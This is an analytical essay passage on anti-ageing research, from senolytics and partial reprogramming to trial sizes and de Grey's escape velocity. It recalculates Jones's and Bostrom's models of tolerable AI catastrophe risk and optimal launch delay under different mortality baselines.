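Some damaged cells stop dividing but do not die, and they release molecules that inflame the tissue around them. Biologists call these cells senescent and the drugs that kill them senolytics. In 2018 Ming Xu and colleagues gave a leukaemia drug, dasatinib, and a plant compound, quercetin, to mice aged 24 to 27 months, which is very old for a mouse. The treated animals lived 36% longer from that point than untreated ones. Because they had little time left, this added only about 6% to their total lifespan.

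Other animal results have been worse. Blagosklonny, who favours drug treatment of ageing, writes that most senolytics failed to extend animals' lives, as did most flavonoids (the family of compounds that includes quercetin). In people, an injection from Unity Biotechnology relieved knee arthritis no better than a placebo in a 2020 trial. In a 2024 trial of 60 women past menopause, dasatinib and quercetin did not reduce the main marker of bone loss.

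The newest approach, partial reprogramming, uses genes that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. Researchers switch these genes on only briefly or leave one out, hoping that the cell will regain some youthful functions while remaining the same type of cell. Cells that revert too far can form tumours. In a 2024 study, mice that received three of the genes at 124 weeks of age lived a median of another 18.5 weeks, compared with 8.9 for untreated mice. The treatment increased remaining life by 109% and total lifespan by about 7%.

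The American company Life Biosciences planned to start the first human trial of partial reprogramming in 2026, in patients with optic nerve damage. Success would show that the method can improve sight, but not that it lengthens lives. Investors are more optimistic than this record might suggest. Altos Labs, which works on reprogramming, started in 2022 with $3 billion.

A baseline for the whole world would depend as much on a treatment's cost as on when it was discovered. Rapamycin and metformin are cheap generic drugs that poorer countries could buy at once. Reprogramming currently relies on viruses to carry genes into cells. Other gene therapies do too, and some of them cost more than $2 million per patient.

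### Why animal results shrink in people

The largest effects come from the simplest organisms. *In Methuselah's Mould* (O'Neill, 2004) includes the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's description of nematode worms in her laboratory that lived six times as long as normal. It also reports that resveratrol, a compound in red wine, lengthened the lives of yeast cells by 70%. David Sinclair of Harvard, whose group made the resveratrol discovery, expected to publish results in mice with diabetes within months. In 2008 GSK paid $720 million for a company he had co-founded to develop such drugs, but closed it five years later. When the American testing programme gave resveratrol to ordinary mice, they did not live longer.

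Primates are a closer comparison with people, though few studies have followed them for life. Blagosklonny cites an experiment on grey mouse lemurs, small primates from Madagascar, in which a diet with 30% fewer calories raised maximum lifespan from 11.3 to 13.8 years, a gain of 22%. The same proportion of an 80-year human life would be almost 18 years, but it isn't clear whether the gain in people would be proportional or closer to the lemurs' two and a half years.

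de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, argues for the smaller figure. He reasons from evolution that a long-lived species should gain roughly the same number of years from scarcity as a short-lived one, and so a much smaller percentage. People would then gain perhaps two or three years from drugs that imitate a low-calorie diet, although other researchers often predicted 20%. De Grey is among the best-known optimists about defeating ageing, so his doubts about the most thoroughly tested drugs carry some weight. He expects large gains only from treatments that repair damage.

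Side effects could shrink the gains further. O'Neill quotes the population biologist Jim Carey, who points out that many experiments leave animals sterile, very thin or abnormal in behaviour, and that reports often fail to mention this. A person might reasonably refuse a treatment that added a few years of life but had these effects.

### How large a trial would have to be

The surest test of a treatment for ageing is whether people who take it live longer. A trial that measures this must be large because few people in their sixties die in any given year. The table below gives the estimated number of volunteers needed for a five-year trial that starts at age 65, splits them equally between drug and placebo, and has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The estimates use the Gompertz population with a life expectancy of about 81.

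| Effect of the drug from age 65 | Years of life added | Volunteers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Halves death rates at once | 6.2 | about 1,100 |
| Cuts death rates by 20% at once | 1.9 | about 9,200 |
| Cuts death rates by 10% at once | 0.9 | about 39,000 |
| Makes death rates climb 20% more slowly with age | 2.6 | about 180,000 |

A drug that halved death rates would be easy to test, which supports Amodei's argument that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. But a drug that only slowed ageing would prevent few deaths in the first five years, because people would start the trial with 65 years of damage. In the last row, death rates after five years are only 9% lower than without the drug. A trial of 9,200 people would probably miss this drug's benefit, even though in the long run it is larger than the one the trial was designed to detect.

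Researchers can reduce these numbers by counting illnesses as well as deaths. TAME would record heart attacks, strokes, cancers and dementia, all of which become more common with age. They could also use a biological clock, which estimates how fast a person is ageing from chemical marks on DNA. Before accepting a clock in place of survival, a regulator would need evidence that drugs that slow the clock also postpone death. Nobody can produce that evidence until at least one drug has postponed death in a long trial.

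Using the wrong measure could also get useless treatments approved. Blagosklonny objects to studies in which a drug supposedly made mice healthier without making them live longer. He argues that these studies must have measured things that do not kill, such as grey hair, because an animal that develops fatal diseases later will die later. He probably goes too far, since a drug might relieve arthritis without affecting survival. But his objection applies to any trial that measures a laboratory score instead of survival.

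The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs for specific diseases or conditions. As of 2025, it had no accepted measure of ageing and had never approved a drug to treat it. That year, its veterinary branch agreed that there was a reasonable expectation that a pill from the company Loyal would lengthen the lives of older dogs, which is one of the steps towards conditional approval. Similar conditional approval for people would let patients take a drug years before anyone knew how well it worked, so analysts would have no clear effect on death rates to put in a baseline.

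### De Grey's escape velocity

If treatments improved fast enough, some people might never need one that stopped ageing outright. De Grey calls the necessary pace "actuarial escape velocity". At that pace, medical progress lowers a person's death rate by more each year than ageing raises it, so their remaining life expectancy grows as time passes.

The Gompertz law gives the threshold. For someone of a fixed age, death rates change by a factor of (1 − r) each year, where r is the yearly fall. That person is also a year older, which multiplies the rate by e^b. Their own death rate therefore changes each year by

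(1 − r) · e^b

This is below 1 when r is greater than 1 − e^(−b), which is 8.6% when the slope b is 0.09. De Grey gets a rounded figure of 10% from the difference in death rates between people a year apart in age.

| Yearly fall in death rates | Where the rate comes from | Change in a person's own death rate each year | Period life expectancy gained each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | Britain's main projection | +8.2% | 0.12 years |
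| 1.9% | Britain's high variant | +7.3% | 0.21 years |
| 2.3% | Japanese women over 65, 1950 to about 2000 | +6.9% | 0.26 years |
| 8.6% | Escape velocity at a slope of 0.09 | 0 | 1.0 years |
| 10% | De Grey's figure | −1.5% | 1.2 years |

At the threshold, period life expectancy rises by one year every year. For older Japanese women it rose about a quarter as fast, which is one of the best long-run improvements on record. Even stroke deaths in Japan, a single cause in a good decade, fell by only about 7% a year in the 1980s.

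De Grey argues that successive generations of therapies could reach the threshold. A first generation that lengthened healthy life by 30% would give its users about 20 more years, which he calls "an eternity in science". Researchers would use those years to develop a second generation that adds another 30%, and so on. Each gain of 20 years requires death rates to fall by about five sixths. After fifty years at escape velocity, death rates at every age would be about 1% of today's.

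If death rates at every age fell by 10% a year and kept falling, someone aged 30 at the start would have a 97% chance of surviving another century, compared with 53% for someone aged 65 and 9% for someone aged 80. De Grey concludes that the first person to live to 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

The weakest point in de Grey's argument is the assumption that progress continues at the same pace. He supports it by listing seven kinds of molecular and cellular damage that accumulate with age and proposing a repair for each. He thinks better versions of these repairs could extend life indefinitely without new conceptual breakthroughs. But if even one important kind of damage were missing from the list, or could not be repaired, people would still die of it. He also concedes that universal access might seem implausible, and considers the lifespan of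 the luckiest people instead. A mortality baseline covers the whole population, so a few people reaching escape velocity would hardly change it.

### Sceptics, optimists and their dates

James Vaupel believed that record life expectancy would keep rising by 2.5 years a decade, but he did not expect an escape. O'Neill quotes him as saying that life expectancy "could be 100 in six decades, but not 500". Sinclair told the same magazine that he would be pleased to give people five extra years with less disease. Even this modest gain would equal about 40 years of progress on the middle baseline.

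S. Jay Olshansky, who argues that rapid gains in life expectancy are over, expects no radical extension this century unless treatments slow ageing itself. His 2024 study gives no probability that treatments will do this. Passages from the study quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* include a warning that any numerical estimate of what future treatments will do is hard to justify, but they also give grounds for optimism about efforts to slow ageing.

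The blog's author, who co-founded a company in the field, replies that seventy years is a long time in medicine. He compares today's treatments with those of the 1950s and calls the longevity industry barely a decade old. Even if researchers needed 20 years to measure whether a therapy worked, he argues, they would still have decades to develop it before 2100. This is a good argument against ruling a treatment out. But a treatment that took decades to arrive would help people who are old now much less, and most of those who would die during a delay to advanced AI are old.

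| Forecast | What it predicts | Does it assume advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Vaupel, 2004 | Life expectancy could reach 100 in six decades, but not 500 | No |
| Sinclair, 2004 | Drugs against ageing within his lifetime, perhaps adding five years | No |
| De Grey, 2004 | Effective rejuvenation in no less than 25 years and possibly 100 | No |
| De Grey, 2021 | 50% chance of escape velocity by 2036 | Not explicitly |
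| Olshansky and colleagues, 2024 | No radical extension this century unless treatments slow ageing | No |
| The inventor Ray Kurzweil, 2024 | Escape velocity in the early 2030s | Yes |
| Amodei, 2024 | 50 to 100 years of medical progress in five to ten | Yes |

Only one row contains a probability, and it comes from de Grey, a campaigner whose record gives little reason to trust his dates. In 2004 he thought that scientists with about $100 million a year would have a high chance, within ten years, of trebling the remaining lifespan of normal, long-lived mice that were already two thirds of the way through their lives. No laboratory has published such a result, although his research foundation never had a budget close to $100 million a year. The 2024 reprogramming study roughly doubled the remaining lifespan of much older mice, which had only about nine weeks left.

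The two forecasts that assume advanced AI cannot serve as a baseline for progress without it, but Amodei's helps show how demanding escape velocity is. If conventional progress would lower death rates by 1% a year, then fitting a century of that progress into a decade would lower them by about 9.5% a year. De Grey's escape velocity is therefore close to the top of what Amodei expects from advanced AI, though de Grey hoped to reach it without advanced AI.

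### What Bostrom's tables leave out

In the comments on Bostrom's paper, DaystarEld asked where the probabilities were for biotechnology that could extend life in the next 20, 30 or 40 years. Another reader answered that Bostrom had covered this by modelling a sudden fall in death rates, which made the best launch date later. DaystarEld replied that the model shows the effect of such a fall but not how likely it is. DaystarEld argued that wherever launching at once is the best option in the main tables, the result rests on an implicit assumption that the chance of life extension without superintelligence is close to zero.

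The complaint describes the method accurately. Bostrom's main formula keeps the death rate at 2.5% a year until advanced AI is launched, so it assumes there is no chance of a treatment for ageing before then. As DaystarEld points out, Bostrom treats safety research far more carefully, with four phases of progress and eight scenarios. But Bostrom acknowledges that a treatment for ageing could justify a much longer wait.

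Bostrom expects no sudden fall in death rates because trials and roll-out take time. In a reply to another commenter, he said that technical progress in longevity medicine had so far been slow, and that it would be hard for expensive treatments to make a global difference. He agreed that faster progress would be a good way to let people wait longer. He also thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the work, and that this was a reason to make any pause as late as possible. He told DaystarEld that he had no numbers to add.

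Bostrom's assumption is a good approximation for short delays. An ordinary drug that enters trials now would not reach patients until the late 2030s, and a trial of ageing would probably take longer. Existing drugs such as rapamycin could spread sooner, but doctors would not know for years whether they lowered death rates. A powerful treatment is therefore very unlikely to reach most people within ten years, and most of the delays in Bostrom's tables are shorter than that.

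The assumption is much harder to defend over 30 or 50 years. If, for illustration, each year brought a 1% chance of an effective treatment, the chance of having one would be about 10% after ten years, 26% after 30 and 39% after 50. Anyone who compares launching now with waiting several decades, or with never launching, as Bostrom does in his simplest model, needs an estimate of this kind.

A chance of zero would also be hard to reconcile with Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years of remaining life, which depends on ageing being treatable and on superintelligence finding out how. If ageing is that treatable, human researchers with several decades, billions of dollars and today's AI should have some chance of finding at least a partial treatment. An analyst who thinks their chance is negligible because ageing is too complicated to reverse should also doubt the 1,400 years. Combining a negligible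 chance with the 1,400 years requires arguing that the remaining problems are too hard for people but not for superintelligence, and the record of ageing research can't settle that.

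## Tolerable risk and optimal delay under different baselines

In their published results, Jones and Bostrom mostly assume a constant death rate without AI, but the same formulas also work with other baselines. The figures below are recalculations that neither has published, except where a result is credited to one of them by name.

### A lower death rate without AI

With γ at 2, one person alive today and consumption set to 1, welfare in Jones's model is

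U = 7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

Jones calculates a tolerable risk of 29.0% for an AI that brings 10% growth and a death rate of 0.5%, based on welfare of 458 with the AI and 325 without it. If the death rate without AI were 0.8% instead of 1%, welfare without it would be 7/0.018 − 1/0.038, or about 363, and the tolerable risk would fall to 20.8%. The table gives the results for other death rates and for the other two values of γ that Jones uses.

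| Death rate without AI | Average lifespan this implies | Tolerable risk, γ = 1.01 | Tolerable risk, γ = 2 | Tolerable risk, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| 0.8% | 125 years | 51.7% | 20.8% | 18.2% |
| 0.67% | 150 years | 47.2% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 40.3% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

When γ is 2, cutting the baseline death rate by a third halves the tolerable risk. The baseline matters less when γ is close to 1, because extra wealth is then valuable enough to justify a large risk by itself.

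The baseline matters most to a planner who hardly discounts the future. When Jones lowers ρ − b to −0.45% and lets AI deliver infinite consumption, the tolerable risk is 91% if AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5%. It falls to 77% if the death rate without AI is 0.67%, to 50% if it is 0.55%, and to 0.3% if it is 0.5%. A permanent difference of 0.05 percentage points in the death rate would therefore justify a 50% risk of human extinction. It is hard to see how anyone could forecast death rates that precisely for the distant future, so the 91% is not a usable estimate.

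### A death rate that keeps falling

Conventional progress would not cut the death rate once and then stop. Suppose the rate starts at 1% and falls by 1% a year. After t years it is 0.01 · e^(−0.01t), and the yearly rates up to that point add up to 1 − e^(−0.01t). With γ at 2, welfare without AI becomes

U = ∫ (7 − e^(−0.02t)) · e^(−0.01t) · e^(−(1 − e^(−0.01t))) dt

with t running from zero to infinity. The first factor is the utility of a year of life as consumption grows 2% a year, the second is discounting, and the third is the effect of deaths on the size of the population. The integral works out at 700 · (1 − 1/e) − 100 · (1 − 2/e), or about 416. If AI still cuts the death rate to 0.5% and holds it there, the tolerable risk is 1 − 416/458, or about 9%.

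That 9% rests on the odd assumption that the death rate with AI stays at 0.5% forever, even though the rate without AI falls below 0.5% after 69 years. Doctors in the world with AI could make the same ordinary discoveries. A more sensible version lets AI bring the first 69 years of progress forward and then do nothing more, so that both worlds have the same death rate after year 69. The tolerable risk is then about 15%. If AI instead halves whatever the death rate would otherwise have been, and the halved rate keeps falling by 1% a year, welfare with AI rises to 542 and the tolerable risk is about 23%.

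| Yearly fall in the death rate without AI | AI holds the rate at 0.5% forever | AI brings the halving forward | AI halves the rate, and it keeps falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 0.5% | 19% | 20% | 27% |
| 1% | 9% | 15% | 23% |
| 1.9% | no risk worth taking | 10% | 18% |

Whether AI's gains replace conventional progress or add to it therefore matters about as much as how fast that progress is. On the fast baseline, the planner would reject even a perfectly safe AI if it froze the death rate at 0.5%, which is a good reason to distrust the second column. The choice between the other two columns depends on the biology. If AI mainly cures heart disease and cancer sooner than people would have, it brings conventional progress forward. If it finds ways to slow ageing that people would never have found, its gains add to that progress.

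These figures overstate the effect of conventional progress in one respect, because m in this model is the population-wide death rate, which falls much more slowly than death rates at each age. If death rates at every age fell 1% a year for a century, the average life would lengthen by about 11 years. In a model that starts from a lifespan of 100 years, that lowers m from 1% to 0.9% and the tolerable risk from 29% to 25%.

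The same correction applies to AI. In the model, an AI that halved death rates at every age without stopping ageing would raise the average lifespan from 100 years to about 108. The tolerable risk would then be about 8%, of which faster growth alone accounts for 5 percentage points. If ordinary medicine would have added those eight years anyway, the tolerable risk falls to about 5%.

### Launch now or never

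If people have 50 years left without superintelligence instead of 40, the tolerable risk under Bostrom's go/no-go rule falls from 97.1% to 96.4% when a successful launch would give them 1,400 years, and from 33.3% to 16.7% when it would give them 60 years.

In the Gompertz population with a life expectancy of 81, a 30-year-old gains about 2 years of life on the slow baseline, 5.5 on the middle one and 10 on the fast one, which is a lot to expect from conventional progress. The table adds these gains to the 40 years that Bostrom assumes. People in poorer countries would gain more if those countries caught up with richer ones.

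| Baseline | Average years left without AI | Tolerable risk if success gives 1,400 years | If success gives 60 years | If success adds 20 years to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 40 | 97.1% | 33% | 33% |
| Slow | 42 | 97.0% | 30% | 32% |
| Middle | 45.5 | 96.8% | 24% | 31% |
| Fast | 50 | 96.4% | 17% | 29% |

Here too, the baseline has a large effect only if AI's gains replace conventional progress. With a fixed 60-year endpoint, AI adds less as ordinary medicine improves, while a 20-year gain on top of the baseline stays the same size.

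Even the 97% could fall if a treatment for ageing that worked as well as AI medicine arrived without advanced AI. Suppose it were certain to reach everyone 40 years from now. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, 37% of the people alive today would still be alive to receive it, and they could then expect another 1,400 years each. The average person alive today could therefore expect about 25 years of life before the treatment and 0.37 · 1,400 years after it, or about 540 years in total. The tolerable risk is then 1 − 540/1,400, or 61%.

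If the treatment has only a 10% chance of arriving, the average is 0.9 · 40 + 0.1 · 540, or 90 years, and the tolerable risk is about 94%. If it instead had a 1% chance of arriving in every future year, a given person's chance of living to see it would be 0.01/(0.01 + 0.025), or two in seven. The average would be about 430 years and the tolerable risk 69%.

The constant 2.5% death rate makes all three figures too high because it has people dying too early. Under the UN's projections, at least 62% of people now alive would survive the next 40 years. If a treatment were certain to arrive by then, the average person would live about 900 years, and the tolerable risk would fall to about 36%. If the treatment had only a 10% chance of arriving, the tolerable risk would fall to 91%.

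Only a treatment comparable to what AI might offer has this effect. If ordinary medicine gave everyone 20 more years of life, the tolerable risk in the 1,400-year case would still be almost 96%. The result also depends on everyone getting the treatment on the day it arrives, including 90-year-olds in poor health.

### The launch condition when the death rate changes

A planner who can choose the launch date needs a rule that works for any path of death rates. Let S(t) be the share of people alive today who are still alive after t years, and let h be the death rate among those survivors at that moment. The probability p that a launch ends in catastrophe falls at the rate r as safety research goes on. A successful launch gives everybody 1/m1 further years. The expected remaining years of someone alive today are then

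E(t) = ∫ S(s) ds + S(t) · (1 − p) / m1

where the integral covers the years from now until the launch.

Waiting one more year has two benefits for a survivor. The person lives through that year for certain instead of risking the launch, which is worth one year, and the launch becomes safer, which is worth r · p / m1 years. Against that, the person has a chance h of dying before the launch and missing a life of (1 − p) / m1 expected years. The planner should launch when the two sides are equal:

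1 + r · p / m1 = h · (1 − p) / m1

Solving for p gives the condition

p = (h − m1) / (h + r)

This is the threshold that follows from Bostrom's formula, except that h is now the death rate at the time of the launch and can change from year to year. The survivors can differ in age, because h is their average death rate. With the 2.5% death rate Bostrom uses and safety improving 10% a year, the threshold is 18.6%. At that threshold, another year of waiting gains the average survivor about 28 years of expected life and loses the same amount.

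The actual death rate among people now alive is about 0.77%, and the UN's projections put it at about 0.9% in ten years, because the group will be older and newborns don't join it. The threshold in ten years is therefore about 7%, and a risk that starts at 20% and falls 10% a year takes ten years to reach it. The next table gives the optimal delay for three death rates, with no discounting and no allowance for a better life after the launch. The rate of 1/60 means that people have 60 years left on average.

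| Death rate before launch | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom) | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 1/60, or 1.7% | 4 years | 12.7 years | 17.2 years |
| UN projections for people now alive | 10 years | 17 years | 21 years |

The choice of starting level adds seven to nine years in every column, while ordinary trends in death rates matter much less. The UN's projections already include death rates falling at roughly the pace of the middle baseline. With no further progress, the ten-year delay would shorten to about nine years, and on the fast baseline it would lengthen to nearly eleven. If the risk today is 50%, the delay ranges from about 16 years with no further progress to about 18.5 on the fast baseline. With Bostrom's own 2.5%, a death rate that fell 1% a year would lengthen the eight-month wait by three weeks.

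The trend has so little effect because safety progress is much faster than medical progress in these examples. When h falls by a tenth, the threshold falls by about a tenth. Researchers who cut the risk by 10% a year need only one more year to reach the lower threshold, while ordinary medicine takes about nine years to lower death rates that much. If safety improved by only 1% a year, the same fall in h would add roughly six years to the wait. Medical trends therefore matter more for anyone who expects safety research to be slow.

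The condition also quantifies the conflict between generations. In the Gompertz population, a 30-year-old has a death rate of about 0.05%, lower than the 0.07% that people would face after a successful launch, so she has nothing to gain from an early launch. If the risk started at 20% and fell 10% a year, the best launch date would be about 20 years away for her and just under four years away for a 65-year-old. An 80-year-old would want to launch at once, because the threshold at that age is about 31%, which is above the starting risk. The ten-year delay is a kind of average that depends on how many people there are of each age.

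Ten years is long partly because the calculation leaves out things that make people impatient. In one of Bostrom's main examples, the planner discounts the future at 3% a year and life is twice as good after the launch. With a risk of 20%, he then recommends launching immediately. With the actual death rate, the same assumptions give a delay of a little over two years, so the correction adds about two years of delay instead of nine.

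A foreseeable treatment for ageing affects timing more than ordinary trends do. Once everyone had a treatment as good as AI medicine, waiting would cause no additional deaths, and the planner could hold off until the AI risk was close to zero. At a death rate of 2.5%, about 80% of people now alive would live to see a successful launch if the planner launched after eight months, so waiting for the treatment is better only if it is due within about nine years. At the actual death rate, the share is about 86% with a launch after ten years, and waiting is better if the treatment is due within about 18 years. Trials and roll-out make a full treatment unlikely that soon, and the calculation assumes that safety research never stalls.

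### Sudden changes in the death rate

Bostrom himself tested different baseline death rates in the model where safety progress comes in phases. Once a sufficiently advanced system exists, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. Life after the launch is twice as good, extra years have diminishing value, and the planner discounts at 3%. In the tests, the annual death rate stays at 2.5% until the system exists, then either doubles to 5% or drops to 1/1,400.

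The table shows the best pause after the system exists, for two of his eight scenarios. In one, the system already exists, and in the other, it arrives in five years and safety improves 5% a year until then. Both use the slower 5% rate for the five-year phase. The percentages are the risk of launching today.

| Death rate during the pause | Discount rate | System exists now: 20% / 50% / 80% risk | System arrives in five years: 20% / 50% / 80% risk |
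|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 5% | 3% | 7 months / 1.3 years / 2.6 years | 4 months / 1.3 years / 1.3 years |
| Stays at 2.5% | 3% | 1.3 years / 1.3 years / 6.3 years | 9 months / 1.3 years / 2.2 years |
| Drops to 1/1,400 | 3% | 1.3 years / 6.3 years / 18 years | 1.3 years / 6.3 years / 7.4 years |
| Drops to 1/1,400 | 1.5% | 5.1 years / 14.9 years / 33.8 years | 1.3 years / 6.3 years / 22.2 years |

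Bostrom says the pauses in the third row are not dramatically longer. His results cover 56 cases, combining eight scenarios with seven levels of initial risk. With ordinary mortality, no pause is longer than 6.3 years. When the death rate drops to 1/1,400, seven pauses exceed ten years, all at an initial risk of 80% or more. With the lower discount rate, 13 pauses exceed ten years. He gives no results for ordinary mortality at that discount rate, so the last row combines the effects of two changes and can't be compared directly with the second.

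Pauses of 1.3 and 6.3 years recur because they end when a phase of safety progress does. The planner's threshold depends on how fast safety is improving, so it jumps when progress slows. Bostrom's formula for the case where life is better after launch gives the threshold in each phase. The figures below leave out the diminishing value of extra years, and including it would lower them somewhat.

| Phase after the system exists | Threshold at a death rate of 5% | At 2.5% | At 0.9% | At 1/1,400 |
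|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four months, risk falls 70% a year | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Next year, 25% a year | 18% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Next five years, 5% a year | 49% | 37% | 26% | 19% |
| Afterwards, 2% a year | 64% | 53% | 40% | 30% |

At the ordinary death rate, the tolerable risk jumps from 12% to 37% when the system has existed for 1.3 years, so a planner who still faces a risk between those figures should launch then. In the scenario with a five-year wait, a risk of 50% today has fallen to about 20% by that point, and the planner launches. After a drop in the death rate, the range is 5% to 19%, so the same planner keeps waiting because 20% is just above it. A risk that starts at 20% has fallen to about 8% by then, which is within the lower range, so the planner launches after 1.3 years at the lower death rate. Because the big safety gains come early, most changes in the tolerable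 risk happen when no planner is close to switching between launching and waiting.

Discounting also weakens the effect. The death rate and the discount rate add up to 5.5% a year at first, and to 3.1% once the death rate is close to zero. Without discounting, and with no improvement in the quality of life, the threshold would be zero and the planner would never launch while any risk remained. Bostrom notes that even if people stopped dying, it could still be best to launch eventually, provided that life after launch is much better, the planner discounts the future and safety keeps improving.

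His tests are narrower than their titles suggest. In them, the death rate changes overnight and only once the system exists, so none covers decades of gradual progress beforehand. They also start from the inflated rate of 2.5%. The 0.9% column in the table shows that correcting the starting point lowers the thresholds by about a third, which is well over half the effect of his drop to 1/1,400. Comparing 2.5% with an even lower death rate therefore understates the effect of a realistic baseline.

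### Which conclusions depend on the baseline

| Conclusion | With the published constant death rate | With other baselines | Does the baseline matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable risk for faster growth alone (Jones, γ = 2) | 4.9% | 4.3% if both worlds have a death rate of 0.5% | Hardly |
| Tolerable risk for growth and a halved death rate (Jones, γ = 2) | 29% | 9–23% if the death rate would fall 1% a year anyway; 25% if only rates at each age fall that fast | Yes, and so does overlap with AI's gains |
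| Tolerable risk for 1,400 more years (Bostrom) | 97% | 96% with fast ordinary progress; 36–61% with a certain treatment for ageing in 40 years | Only if it includes a treatment for ageing |
| Tolerable risk when success gives 60 years (Bostrom) | 33% | 17% on the fast baseline; 29% if AI's gains come on top | Yes, if AI's gains replace conventional progress |
| Delay for a 20% risk that falls 10% a year, undiscounted | 8 months | About 10 years at the actual death rate; 9–11 years across ordinary trends | The level matters greatly, the trend little |
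| Pause once the system exists, for a risk of 20–50% today and a five-year wait (Bostrom) | 9 months to 1.3 years | 1.3–6.3 years if the death rate drops to 1/1,400 | Somewhat, and only after a very large fall |
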